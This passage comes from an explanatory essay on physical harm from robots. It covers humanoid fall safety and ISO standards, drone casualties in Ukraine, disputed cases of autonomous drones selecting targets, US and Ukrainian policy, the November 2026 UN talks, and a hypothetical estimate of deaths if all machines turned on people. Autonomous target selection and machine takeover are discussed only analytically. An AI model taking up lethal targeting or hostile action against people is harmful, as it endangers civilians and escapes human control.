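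Another answer is to make the robot stop without falling. Cutting the power is usually the safest way to stop an ordinary factory arm in an emergency, but it makes a robot that balances on two legs collapse. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an early safety controller sat outside the robot, and that the robot fell if communication failed. The company later put a separate safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has halted without falling over.

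Researchers have also tried to soften robots' falls. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that when a life-size humanoid fell, padding reduced the area of its surface under very high pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. *SafeFall* (2025) reports that software trained to control the robot's fall reduced the peak contact force by 68%. Both teams wanted to protect the robot, and neither result shows that a bystander would be safer. Padding would probably help a bystander, but the trained robot sometimes stretches out an arm to absorb the impact, and the arm could hit somebody standing next to it.

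Agility's newest way to limit the harm from a fall is to lower the robot beforehand. When Digit 5 detects a person nearby, it can go round them, stand still or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass fell 0.9 metres, the fall would release over 1,100 joules. Crouching would halve that energy if it halved the height of the centre of mass.

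Crouching works only if the sensors notice the person in time and the robot is still in balance, so it does not solve the problem Brooks raised of a robot that has already begun to fall. Agility claims less than its publicity might suggest. It defines "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers, whereas Brooks was asking for robots that a frail person could lean on. All the earlier Digits Agility has deployed work behind barriers, so its 65,000 hours of operation are little evidence of how Digit 5 will behave without them. The first customers are due to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

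### Fences, distances and force limits

Safety standards for factory robots rely on three main methods. The oldest is to keep people out with a fence. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) cites ISO 13857, which covers the size and position of fences so that nobody can reach over or around them, and ISO 13855, which covers devices such as light curtains and laser scanners that detect a person who comes too close.

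With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. The distance needed depends on how fast both move. If somebody walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres. The robot therefore has to react while they are more than 0.8 metres away, with an allowance for its own movement.

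Power and force limiting permits contact but caps how hard the robot can hit or squeeze, using the limits for each body region in the table above. Zanella and colleagues point out that, because the speed in the formula is relative, a person who runs into a stationary robot can be hurt, and no control software could prevent it.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025 and added most of the 2016 specification to it. Zanella and colleagues report that the new edition kept the contact limits unchanged. However, ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) explains that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can be collaborative. A buyer can no longer assume that a light arm with rounded edges is safe whatever it holds.

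Existing safety standards did not address the hazards of industrial robots that have to actively balance, according to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO is now drafting that standard as ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means consultation on the draft has begun. In September 2026, *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, an Italian report from TecnoAndroid, still described it as under committee review, with a vote of 89 member countries to follow. A second part, on how to install such robots safely for a particular job, is to come later.

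The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a show like the one in Xinjiang. ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots outside industry. The pain limits are based on healthy adults and may not protect children. A review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), found that standards were lagging behind the technology. ISO's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

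### The assumption that nobody means harm

All these measures are designed to prevent accidents. ISO's draft for balancing robots covers machines "used as intended" and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a summary of the first part of ISO 10218, excludes military and police robots. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements, but these address outside interference only as far as it affects the safety of industrial robots.

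If somebody wanted a robot to hurt people, physical limits would be more dependable safeguards than software limits. Anyone with access to the software can change a robot's speed limit or the distance at which it stops. A separate safety computer like Digit's makes tampering harder, because an intruder may have to defeat two systems. A light arm with weak motors cannot hit hard whatever its software does, although it could still hold a knife, and an arm bolted to the floor cannot follow anyone out of the room.

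Weight and speed matter much less once a robot carries a weapon. A small drone can carry a kilogram of TNT, which releases about 4.2 million joules when it explodes, roughly 5,000 times the energy of the 91 kg humanoid's fall.

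## When a drone kills a soldier, is it the machine or a person that kills?

Both armies in Ukraine rely on drones that carry explosives, and these now seem to cause most casualties at the front. The best known are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. According to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), they often cost only several hundred dollars, and thousands of drones fly over the 1,200-kilometre front every day.

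Andriy Meskov, a 42-year-old Ukrainian soldier and drone pilot, told Reuters how a drone wounded him. Drones chased him and two comrades as they returned from an assignment, and the three ran into a building, "not really expecting that it would follow us". Meskov had no time to pick up his rifle. A drone bounced off his helmet and exploded near his leg, shattering his knee.

In 2012 Munroe expected most robots to fail at pursuing a person through a building, which is what the drone did with Meskov. But FPV drones normally have a pilot, so another soldier was probably watching Meskov on a screen and steering the drone after him. Whether such cases count against Munroe's prediction depends on how much the machine did without the pilot.

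### Three figures for the share of casualties

Drones caused up to 80% of casualties in 2025, compared with less than 10% in 2022, according to a report by the French Institute of International Relations that Reuters cited in February 2026. These casualties include both the killed and the wounded, apparently on both sides.

Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him* (2026) reports a higher figure from President Volodymyr Zelensky, who claimed that drones caused 96% of Russian losses in March 2026. He said drones had killed or severely wounded roughly 34,000 soldiers that month, while artillery and everything else accounted for 1,363. Those numbers do work out to 96%, but they are a government's figures for its enemy's losses, and they leave out the lightly wounded. Ukraine also has a reason to advertise its drones, because it wants foreign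 money to build more.

The third figure, 60%, measures firepower, which is what an army sends at the enemy, rather than the casualties that result. At a briefing on 6 February, Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said that drones made up roughly 60% of the firepower used along the front line and artillery about 40%, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*.

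The figures of 60% and 80% fit together easily. If drones supply 60% of the firepower and cause 80% of the casualties, a unit of drone firepower causes about 2.7 times as many casualties as a unit of artillery fire:

(80 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.7

That is plausible, because a pilot can follow a moving man, while gunners fire many shells only to keep soldiers under cover. With Zelensky's 96%, the same calculation gives a ratio of 16. Syrskyi did not explain how he measured firepower, so neither ratio is precise, but 16 is high enough to suggest that the counting method contributed to it. A count of confirmed strikes would probably miss more of artillery's victims than of drones', because only the drones film their approach. Several drones may also hit the same man, and a careless count would include him more than once.

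The rise from 4% to 33% in Litnarovych's headline is in the share of effective fire damage that Syrskyi attributed to the dedicated drone force Ukraine set up in the summer of 2025. It is easy to misread as a hit rate. Ordinary brigades also fly drones, which probably explains why 33% is so far below 60%.

### How well anyone has checked them

Syrskyi said every confirmed strike must be verified, but the Ukrainian military does the verifying. The French institute is independent of both armies, though like any outsider it has to rely heavily on what the armies and their soldiers report.

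On 15 July John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that newly arrived Russian recruits survived an average of 20 to 30 minutes at the front, and that his agency's intelligence was consistent with some of the open-source reporting. Euromaidan Press introduces its article by saying that American intelligence matches the Ukrainian reports, but Ratcliffe was talking about survival times and did not confirm the 96% figure. A later Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, puts the drones' share of Russian casualties at about 70% and names no source. It is reasonable to believe that drones cause most casualties, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

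Some deaths that drones help to cause would not be counted as drone deaths. Viacheslav Kurinnyi, the chief doctor at a military hospital in Kharkiv, told Reuters that the danger to vehicles had pushed the average evacuation time beyond three days. Army doctors traditionally aim to treat a wounded soldier within an hour. One patient reached the hospital after wearing a tourniquet for more than two months. If a shell wounds a soldier and he dies because no ambulance can cross the open ground, a statistician would attribute his death to artillery.

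Most drones do not hit a soldier. Ukraine makes roughly 10 million a year, or about 830,000 a month. If its forces used drones as fast as factories made them, they used about 25 for each Russian casualty Zelensky counted in March. The number of attack drones per casualty must be lower, since many drones only carry cameras or supplies, and others attack vehicles or enemy drones. Still, one Ukrainian soldier told Reuters that he had seen 54 drones attack one target within an hour. Munroe's complaint that robots are unreliable may still apply to individual drones, but they are cheap enough that an army can afford to lose most of them.

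Even if Zelensky's figure were ten times too high, drones would have killed or severely wounded 3,400 people in one month. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces over 26 years. The difference comes mostly from how people use the robots, not from the robots' strength or skill. In a factory, people try to keep the robot from hurting anyone, while in a war they load it with explosives and send it at the enemy.

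### The work behind one attack

Suppose an FPV drone hits a soldier as he crosses a field. Factory workers assembled the drone from motors, batteries, a camera and a small computer. Other soldiers drove it towards the front, charged its batteries, attached the explosive and launched it. A pilot steered it by radio, found the man on a screen and decided, alone or on a commander's order, to attack him. The drone destroys itself, so nobody has to repair it, but somebody has to repair the larger aircraft that drop bombs and return.

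A piloted drone's weak point is its radio link. If the enemy jams the signal, the picture breaks up and the pilot loses control, often just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Engineers therefore automated the last part of the flight early. The pilot marks a target in the picture, and the software keeps it in the centre of the camera's view while the drone flies towards it. The drone can then hit the target the pilot chose without a radio link.

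In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reported that autonomous navigation in the last stretch could raise the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also found that people still made the decision to strike and that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration. Accounts from 2026 describe the same division of work between drones and people in most Ukrainian units. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st drone regiment, quoted in the 24tv.ua news report *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, describes systems that lock on to targets, track them and steer themselves over the final metres. He says that his soldiers do not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator.

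Ukrainian officials report a bigger shift toward autonomy in Russian drones. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the V2U, a Russian model that finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says the drone can also select targets. Its main processor is a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia.

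| Task | Who usually does it | What software or robots have taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Building the drone | Workers at drone factories and parts makers in several countries | Nothing that removes the need for these workers |
| Supplying it | Soldiers | Ground robots carry some loads |
| Launching it | Soldiers | Nothing reported |
| Steering it to the area | A pilot, by radio | Some models navigate by camera |
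| Choosing the target | A pilot or commander | Some Russian models, according to Ukrainian officials, and one claimed Ukrainian test |
| Steering the last metres | A pilot | Lock-on software, on many drones |
| Repairing or replacing it | Soldiers and factory workers | Nothing reported |

Automation has advanced furthest in the final seconds of an attack. Almost everything before the launch still requires human work, and a unit would soon have to stop attacking if people stopped supplying it with batteries or drones.

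### Libya in 2020

For several years, the best-known claim that a machine had chosen its own victims concerned the civil war in Libya. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council the next year that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopter, had hunted down the convoys. The panel also wrote that some of these weapons were autonomous and programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

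The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that was choosing its own targets. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report, also says that the UN account suggested possible autonomous use and that nobody recorded a confirmed death. Many weapons have an automatic mode that soldiers don't always use, so the existence of the mode is weak evidence that they used it in a particular attack.

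dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* described similar reports from 2023. Ukrainian drones had supposedly found and attacked targets without human help. The targets were vehicles, not infantry, but a truck usually has a driver, so these attacks could still kill people.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 New Scientist published a more specific claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. At a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy, he said Ukrainian forces had tested ten autonomous quadcopters about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. According to Glavcom, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched the area and attacked what it recognised.

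Nobody could watch the drones or intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was no connection to the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed". The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy described the result of the attack as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

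There is no video of the attack, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed that the test took place. The later flight could show dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but not what had killed the soldiers, because that part of the front was full of artillery and piloted drones. To rule these out, an investigator would need pictures of the same ground just before the test, or fragments of the test drones from beside the bodies.

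The date is also slightly odd, because 24tv.ua and Glavcom both place the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 Russia was advancing on Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a small local counterattack or been vague about the year.

His story is believable, but it rests on his word alone. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he sells drones and Ukraine's restrictions limit what he can sell. But if he were inventing a success for his industry, he might have claimed more than a couple of soldiers and one truck for ten drones. The technology he described was also within reach in 2024.

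Some later summaries made the claim sound much firmer. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, calls the test "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The entry labels that summary as AI-generated and adds no new evidence. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) is more careful. It traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy and discusses what would follow if it were true.

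### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A month after that story appeared, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and this time investigators had wreckage to examine. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station on 6 July. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

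Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had picked the exact target once the drone arrived. The target was probably a group of propane tanks, which the drone missed. International Business Times explains that developers train such software on thousands of images until it recognises categories such as "military truck" or "person". Investigators found Nvidia computers in the debris from this attack and others in the region, and noticed that the drones had no communication antennas.

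This is better evidence than there is for the ten-drone test. Ukrainian commanders suspected that software was in control because the antennas were missing. Missing antennas alone do not rule out a pilot, since both armies also fly drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, but International Business Times reports that further forensic work confirmed the suspicion. The wreckage is less informative about the software's intended target, so the investigators say only that it was "most likely" the tanks. All the investigators quoted are Ukrainian officials or experts who studied the wreckage in a country at war with Russia, and nobody outside Russia has seen the operators' instructions.

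People made the most important decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be. The International Business Times headline, which calls the drone "guided entirely by AI", leaves this out. If a pilot had dropped an unguided bomb on the station, he would not have picked out Bubynets either, and few would say that the bomb had chosen her. The software selected between objects at a place where its operators already wanted an explosion. It apparently selected the tanks, so it probably did not select any of the three people who died.

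For these reasons, it makes sense to count the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as enabled harm, and to note that software chose the point of impact. The ten-drone test is harder to classify, because the people who launched the drones didn't know which soldiers were in the area, or perhaps whether there were any. But they sent the drones to kill whoever was there, so the test also counts as enabled harm if it happened as Kokhanovskyy described.

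About five people died in these two cases, a tiny fraction of the casualties that piloted drones cause in a month. The true number could be much higher. Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so an army could use them often without outsiders finding out.

### What landmines already do

Machines have long killed people without a human decision at the moment of death. A soldier buries a landmine and leaves, and years later somebody steps on it. The pressure closes a switch or releases a firing pin, and the explosive detonates. By then the soldier may be dead, and the victim may be a farmer or a child born after the war ended.

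A simple mine has no computer and cannot move, so it is not a robot. But it comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody makes a further decision once it is armed, although one could argue that a pressure switch doesn't "select" anybody. When a mine kills someone, we blame whoever laid it or the government that ordered it, and hardly anyone says that the mine decided to kill, even though the person who laid it knew nothing about the victim.

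Kokhanovskyy's description of his drones would fit a minefield quite well, since soldiers mark out an area and the weapon attacks whatever it detects there. If the drones really did attack everything they recognised, they could not have spared a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, just as a mine cannot.

However, drones differ from mines in where they can kill and for how long. A mine kills only a person who comes to it, so the soldier who lays it controls exactly where it can kill, though not when. A drone searches for people, so its users have less control over the place. But a mine can stay dangerous for decades, while a small quadcopter is harmless once its battery is flat, unless its explosive remains live on the ground. In a populated area, a hundred forgotten mines could easily kill more civilians than a hundred autonomous drones that search for ten minutes.

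### Is the drone a weapon or a fighter?

The landmine supports the view that a drone is a weapon people use, however advanced its software. People decide to fight, build the drone, carry it forward and launch it at an enemy they want dead. Lock-on software doesn't change this much, because the pilot still sees the man and chooses him, just a few seconds earlier. On this view, the Ukrainian casualty figures show how effectively people can kill with cheap robots, but they aren't evidence that robots would kill without people.

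The opposite view rests on how drones are changing. Munroe doubted that a machine could find and recognise a person. In 2012 drones needed a human pilot for both tasks, but by 2026 software could do some of this work on a computer that anyone can buy. Jamming gives both armies a reason to keep automating, because a drone that doesn't need its pilot can work without a radio link. Mako expects commanders to feel that taking people out of the decision is a practical necessity. Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, has called full autonomy the next step in warfare, though Glavcom reports that he expected it to take years.

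Not everyone expects the human role to keep shrinking. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that human control is still more effective and more ethical. The ten-drone project's lack of progress since its test is consistent with his view. But Kokhanovskyy blames government restrictions, so the project may have stalled for reasons unrelated to how well the drones worked.

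The two readings conflict less if we ask how far the decision to launch determines who will die. With a piloted FPV drone it determines little, because a person chooses the victim later, on the screen. With a drone that searches for its own target, the launch is the last human decision. That decision leaves little to chance if the drone heads for a known building with a few minutes of battery, but a great deal if it can roam over a whole district for a day. The human role would be considerably smaller with the roaming drone, even though somebody still pressed the button.

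For Munroe's argument, the decision to attack matters more than the choice of target. Even when software picks which of three trucks to hit, people decide whether to fight the war and whether to send another drone. None of these cases, including the disputed ones, involved a machine starting an attack that no person wanted. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that robots can now reach and kill people, which Munroe doubted most robots could do in 2012. It is much weaker evidence for a robot uprising, and it closely matches his 2018 cartoon, in which people command the swarms.

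### American and Ukrainian rules

No international treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons, but the general law of war still applies to them. As Mako explains, that law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use. But if a drone attacks the wrong target by itself, it may be hard to show who was at fault: the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the government that approved it.

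The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets requirements for testing and review. Mako complains that "appropriate" remains unclear, especially where jamming cuts the operator off. An officer who judges that an area contains only enemy soldiers and then releases a drone that searches it could argue that he has already exercised his judgement.

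American policy is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. That can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official described the present and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

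In early June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That period ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services.

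Ukraine's official position is stricter. Mako reports that Ukraine says it does not deploy systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Descriptions of this rule vary. Glavcom attributes it to the defence ministry and says a person must identify and confirm the target. dev.ua says the ban concerns attacks on enemy personnel, which might allow a drone to choose an empty truck by itself. But 24tv.ua reports that Kokhanovskyy's interceptors also need a person's confirmation, although they attack Russian Shahed drones rather than people, so the rule may be broader than dev.ua suggests.

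It is also unclear whether the rule was in force when the ten drones supposedly flew. If it was, the soldiers who launched them either broke it or had special permission, and either way the government would have a reason not to confirm the test. The government's silence is therefore not strong evidence that the story is false. Glavcom reports that officials are now discussing with defence companies whether to relax the restrictions.

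### The review conference of November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and negotiated until the early morning of the 21st. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year.

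Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because earlier meetings had only discussed the subject. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and countries will have no new international obligations from these talks until at least 2028.

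The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

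Support is wider outside the convention. In October, 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The convention has only 128 members, so at least 35 of those countries do not belong to it. But a vote for a resolution commits a government to very little, and some of the 163 might hesitate to sign a treaty that limited their own armies.

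The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ten drones, as Kokhanovskyy described them, would clearly fall under the ban. The Zaporizhzhia drone might not, since its software was apparently looking for propane tanks. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilian objects, but this did not protect the people at the petrol station. So a ban on machines that target people would also need strict limits on where armies may use machines that target objects.

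Governments might get round the consensus rule as they did with landmines. In 1996 the members of the same convention agreed on restrictions that many governments considered too weak. Those governments negotiated a separate treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, which opened for signature in 1997. Most of the world's countries joined, but the United States, Russia and Israel never did.

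## If every machine turned on people today, how much could it do?

The drones in Ukraine attack because people want them to, and soldiers charge, load and launch them. In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe imagined the machines of 2012 attacking without human help. He considered each class of machine in turn and concluded that most would achieve little. Each of his jokes depends on an assumption about what machines could do, so we can go through the same classes and check which assumptions are still true in 2026.

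### Laboratory robots and humanoids

Munroe began with laboratory robots, which he expected to crash into closed doors and fall over. Hours later, most of those that got out would be in a nearby bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a human. He assumed that robots could not open doors, stay on their feet or tell people from objects.

These assumptions were reasonable. Even three years later, robots struggled with everyday tasks at the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency in which they had to climb stairs, turn valves and use a saw. *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, an essay Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, reports that all but three teams failed to get their robot out of a stationary car, and it recommends closing a door as a defence against robots.

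Doors and thresholds no longer stop the best legged robots. explain xkcd notes that the 2018 Boston Dynamics video seems to undercut Munroe's assurance, although a reader commented there that the door had a lever and a round knob would be harder. Legged robots can now climb stairs too, and ordinary software can pick out a person in a camera image. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) mentions humanoids running and boxing at China's robot games in August.

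But a robot that can box in a ring can't necessarily find somebody in an unfamiliar building. Scientific American warns that people tend to assume a machine that does something hard can also do what they find easy. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, says most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, according to Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

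There are many more humanoids than in 2012, but nobody knows exactly how many. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Two research firms put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and just over 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. China's new national registry had given identity codes to more than 28,000 robots by May, according to NewsGhana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* (2026).

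The highest figure comes from a Chinese ministry official, who said that humanoid production had passed 40,000 by the end of June (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). It is unclear whether he meant the first half of the year or all years together. The second reading fits the other figures better, because NewsGhana gives worldwide shipments of about 18,000 for 2025, and adding 22,000 for the first half of 2026 makes 40,000. About 50,000 humanoids worldwide is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2026.

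Some of these machines would not fit most people's idea of a humanoid. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), a Spanish-language report, says that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects to the other, Agibot, counting robots on wheels. The same article says that about a third of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, and only 12.8% into manufacturing. A robot in a show is at least close to people, as the kick in Xinjiang demonstrated, but it is probably switched off for most of the week.

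### Phones and household robots

Munroe thought phones could run up credit card bills, make piercing noises and vibrate their way off kitchen tables onto people's toes. Phones still can't move around, so he is still right about the direct harm they could do.

He also considered battlebots, the small armoured machines that hobbyists build to fight each other. He pointed out that a person could escape one by sitting on the kitchen counter and destroy it by letting the sink overflow. The same defence would work against most household robots. Notimérica reports that companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 robots for professional services such as transport and cleaning. Most robots people buy are therefore household machines, such as vacuum cleaners, which could do little worse than trip somebody.

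The professional robots are more dangerous, because some are heavy enough to crush a person. Nearly half of those sold in 2025, about 117,500, were for transport and logistics. But many of these work in warehouses, which people could leave.

### Factory arms

The biggest robots in Munroe's survey were factory arms, which he dismissed because they were bolted to the floor. Once everyone had fled, in his account, the arms could only stop assembling things or assemble more of them.

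IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of factory robots in operation in 2025 at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Companies installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China.

Most of these robots still cannot move from where they stand, so they could harm only people within reach. If we assume that one robot in a hundred has a worker beside it, 50,000 people would be in danger at the start. Those who escaped the first few seconds would be safe once they stepped out of reach. Even a tenfold increase in factory robots would add little danger for people outside the factories.

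### Cars

Munroe considered cars a greater threat. Most cars are parked at any moment, and in 2012 a parked car had almost no way to tell where it was going without a driver, so it could only accelerate blindly. He noted that it would find many more trees and telephone poles to hit than people. Cars already on the road would be more dangerous, mainly to the people inside them.

To estimate how many cars are moving, he divided the distance Americans drive in a year by the average speed of a moving car:

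3 trillion miles ÷ 30 miles per hour = 100 billion hours of driving a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so about 11 million cars are moving at any moment on average, which Munroe rounded to ten million. They carry ten million drivers and, he guessed, a few million passengers. The number of moving cars would be much higher at rush hour and lower at night.

He thought these people could fight back. A car's computers might control the throttle and switch off the power steering, but the driver could still steer through the mechanical link to the wheels and pull the parking brake. He concluded that cars would "take a heavy toll, but not a decisive one".

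His assumption that cars are blind is weaker now, because many new cars have cameras and radar for automatic braking, and a driverless car can find its way around a city. But driverless cars are still a tiny fraction of the ten million on American roads, even when every company's cars are counted. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000, with reported plans for 8,000 by the end of 2026.

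The mechanical link is also less of a safeguard than it was. Most new cars have electric power steering, in which a motor helps turn the wheels, and lane-keeping systems use that motor to steer, though the driver can normally overpower it. A few models, such as Tesla's Cybertruck, have no mechanical link and transmit the driver's steering electronically. These are a small minority of the cars on the road, so Munroe's assumption still holds for most drivers, but it will hold for fewer as manufacturers replace old models.

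### Bomb-disposal robots and drones

Munroe found bomb-disposal and riot-control robots a little more menacing than battlebots, but he thought there were too few to matter and that most were in storage. He expected that if a prototype with a machine gun got loose, a couple of firefighters would subdue it in seconds.

Armies now have many more ground robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) describes a scheme in which Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and exchange them for drones, ground robots and other equipment. The article also lists ground robots among the Russian targets that Ukrainian forces have hit, so soldiers evidently can destroy them, though they usually use explosives. It would be dangerous for two firefighters to try it by hand.

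Munroe thought military drones would come closest to the killer robots of films, at least until they ran out of fuel and missiles. Only part of the fleet would be in the air when the attack began, and the rest would be stuck in their hangars.

Drones are no longer scarce, since Ukraine alone makes roughly 10 million a year, but Munroe's other assumptions still largely hold. A small quadcopter has a shorter flight time than the aircraft he had in mind, and an FPV drone carries one explosive charge. Most drones are on a shelf or in a crate at any moment. Soldiers attach the explosive shortly before launch, so a drone in a crate would be unarmed as well as unable to get out.

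### A formula for the number of deaths

The same few limits recur in every class, so we can put them in a formula:

D ≤ N × a × r × k

Here D is the number of people the machines kill directly and N is the number of machines. The share able to act at once is a, which leaves out machines that are switched off, uncharged or locked away. The share of those that reach a person is r. The last factor, k, is the average number of people each machine that reaches a person kills before it breaks, runs out of energy or is stopped. The result is an upper limit only if every value is at least as high as the true one. D excludes harm by withdrawal.

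The table gives an upper limit and a lower, more realistic guess for humanoids worldwide and for moving cars in the United States.

| Factor | Humanoids, realistic guess | Humanoids, upper limit | Moving US cars, realistic guess | Moving US cars, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines (N) | 50,000 (estimated) | 100,000 (assumed) | 10 million (Munroe's estimate) | 10 million (Munroe's estimate) |
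| Share able to act at once (a) | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Share that reach a person (r) | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (people are inside) | 100% (people are inside) |
| Deaths per machine (k) | 0.1 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 0.02 (assumed) | 0.2 (assumed) |
| **Deaths (D)** | **50** | **50,000** | **40,000** | **2 million** |

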